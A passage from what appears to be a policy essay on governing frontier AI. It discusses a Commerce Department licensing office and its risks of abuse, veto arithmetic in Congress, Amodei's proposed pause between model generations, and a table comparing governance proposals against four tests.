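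A power to block models can protect the public, but a government can also use it to punish a company. A president with a licensing office inside the Commerce Department could do this more easily than the Pentagon did with the supply-chain label it used against Anthropic, because the office could leave an application unanswered. Presidents may also favour companies they like. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump personally lobbied Nvidia's board before it reinstated its chief executive. Fixed deadlines, published reasons and a right of appeal would limit both kinds of abuse, and matter most under the MONITOR Act, because companies would need permission each time.

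None of the proposals is law. Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump has resisted measures that might hold the industry back. To reach the two thirds of each house needed to override a veto, Democrats would need the votes of about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz as hoping for common ground on catastrophic risk. But Cruz opposes a separate committee on AI, and Lau and colleagues report that some incoming Democratic committee leaders in the House do too, because they want to protect their own jurisdictions.

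Amodei wants a federal law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, explains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei regards his proposals as a minimum and opposes a broad ban on state laws. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's own standards badly inadequate and thinks its attempt to lead by example also encourages others to race. A legal minimum would at least bind companies that feel no pressure to follow Anthropic's example.

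### The proposals against the four tests

None of these arrangements has yet governed frontier AI, so the table compares designs rather than records.

| Proposal | Can it act? | Can a partial interest capture it? | Can it correct its mistakes? | Can others resist it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single project | Quickly, once governments agree to create it | Yes, and whoever does so gains everything | Poorly, with no rival to compare it with | Hardly, if it has the only advanced AI |
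| Buterin's diffusion and defence | Slowly in an emergency | Less easily, though chips remain concentrated | Developers can learn from each other, but nobody can recall a published model | Yes, including people who mean harm |
| Middle-power coalition | Only while its members agree | A superpower can win over a member | Members can renegotiate or leave | Yes, by finding other suppliers |
| Professions, insurers and purchasers | In their own fields, but not over training | Yes, by members protecting their jobs | Fairly well, one field at a time | Yes, unless one body can ban a tool outright |
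| Limits agreed by companies | Quickly, if companies keep their word | Yes, by the companies themselves | Only if outsiders can check the figures | Customers and small rivals have little say |
| The *Digital Gorilla* scheme | Uncertain, with so many bodies involved | Less easily at local level than at the centre | Yes, if expiry dates work | Yes, though a local veto stops at the boundary |
| Regulator in the Commerce Department | Yes, over American companies | Yes, by the industry or a president | Through Congress and the courts | Through the courts and stricter state laws |
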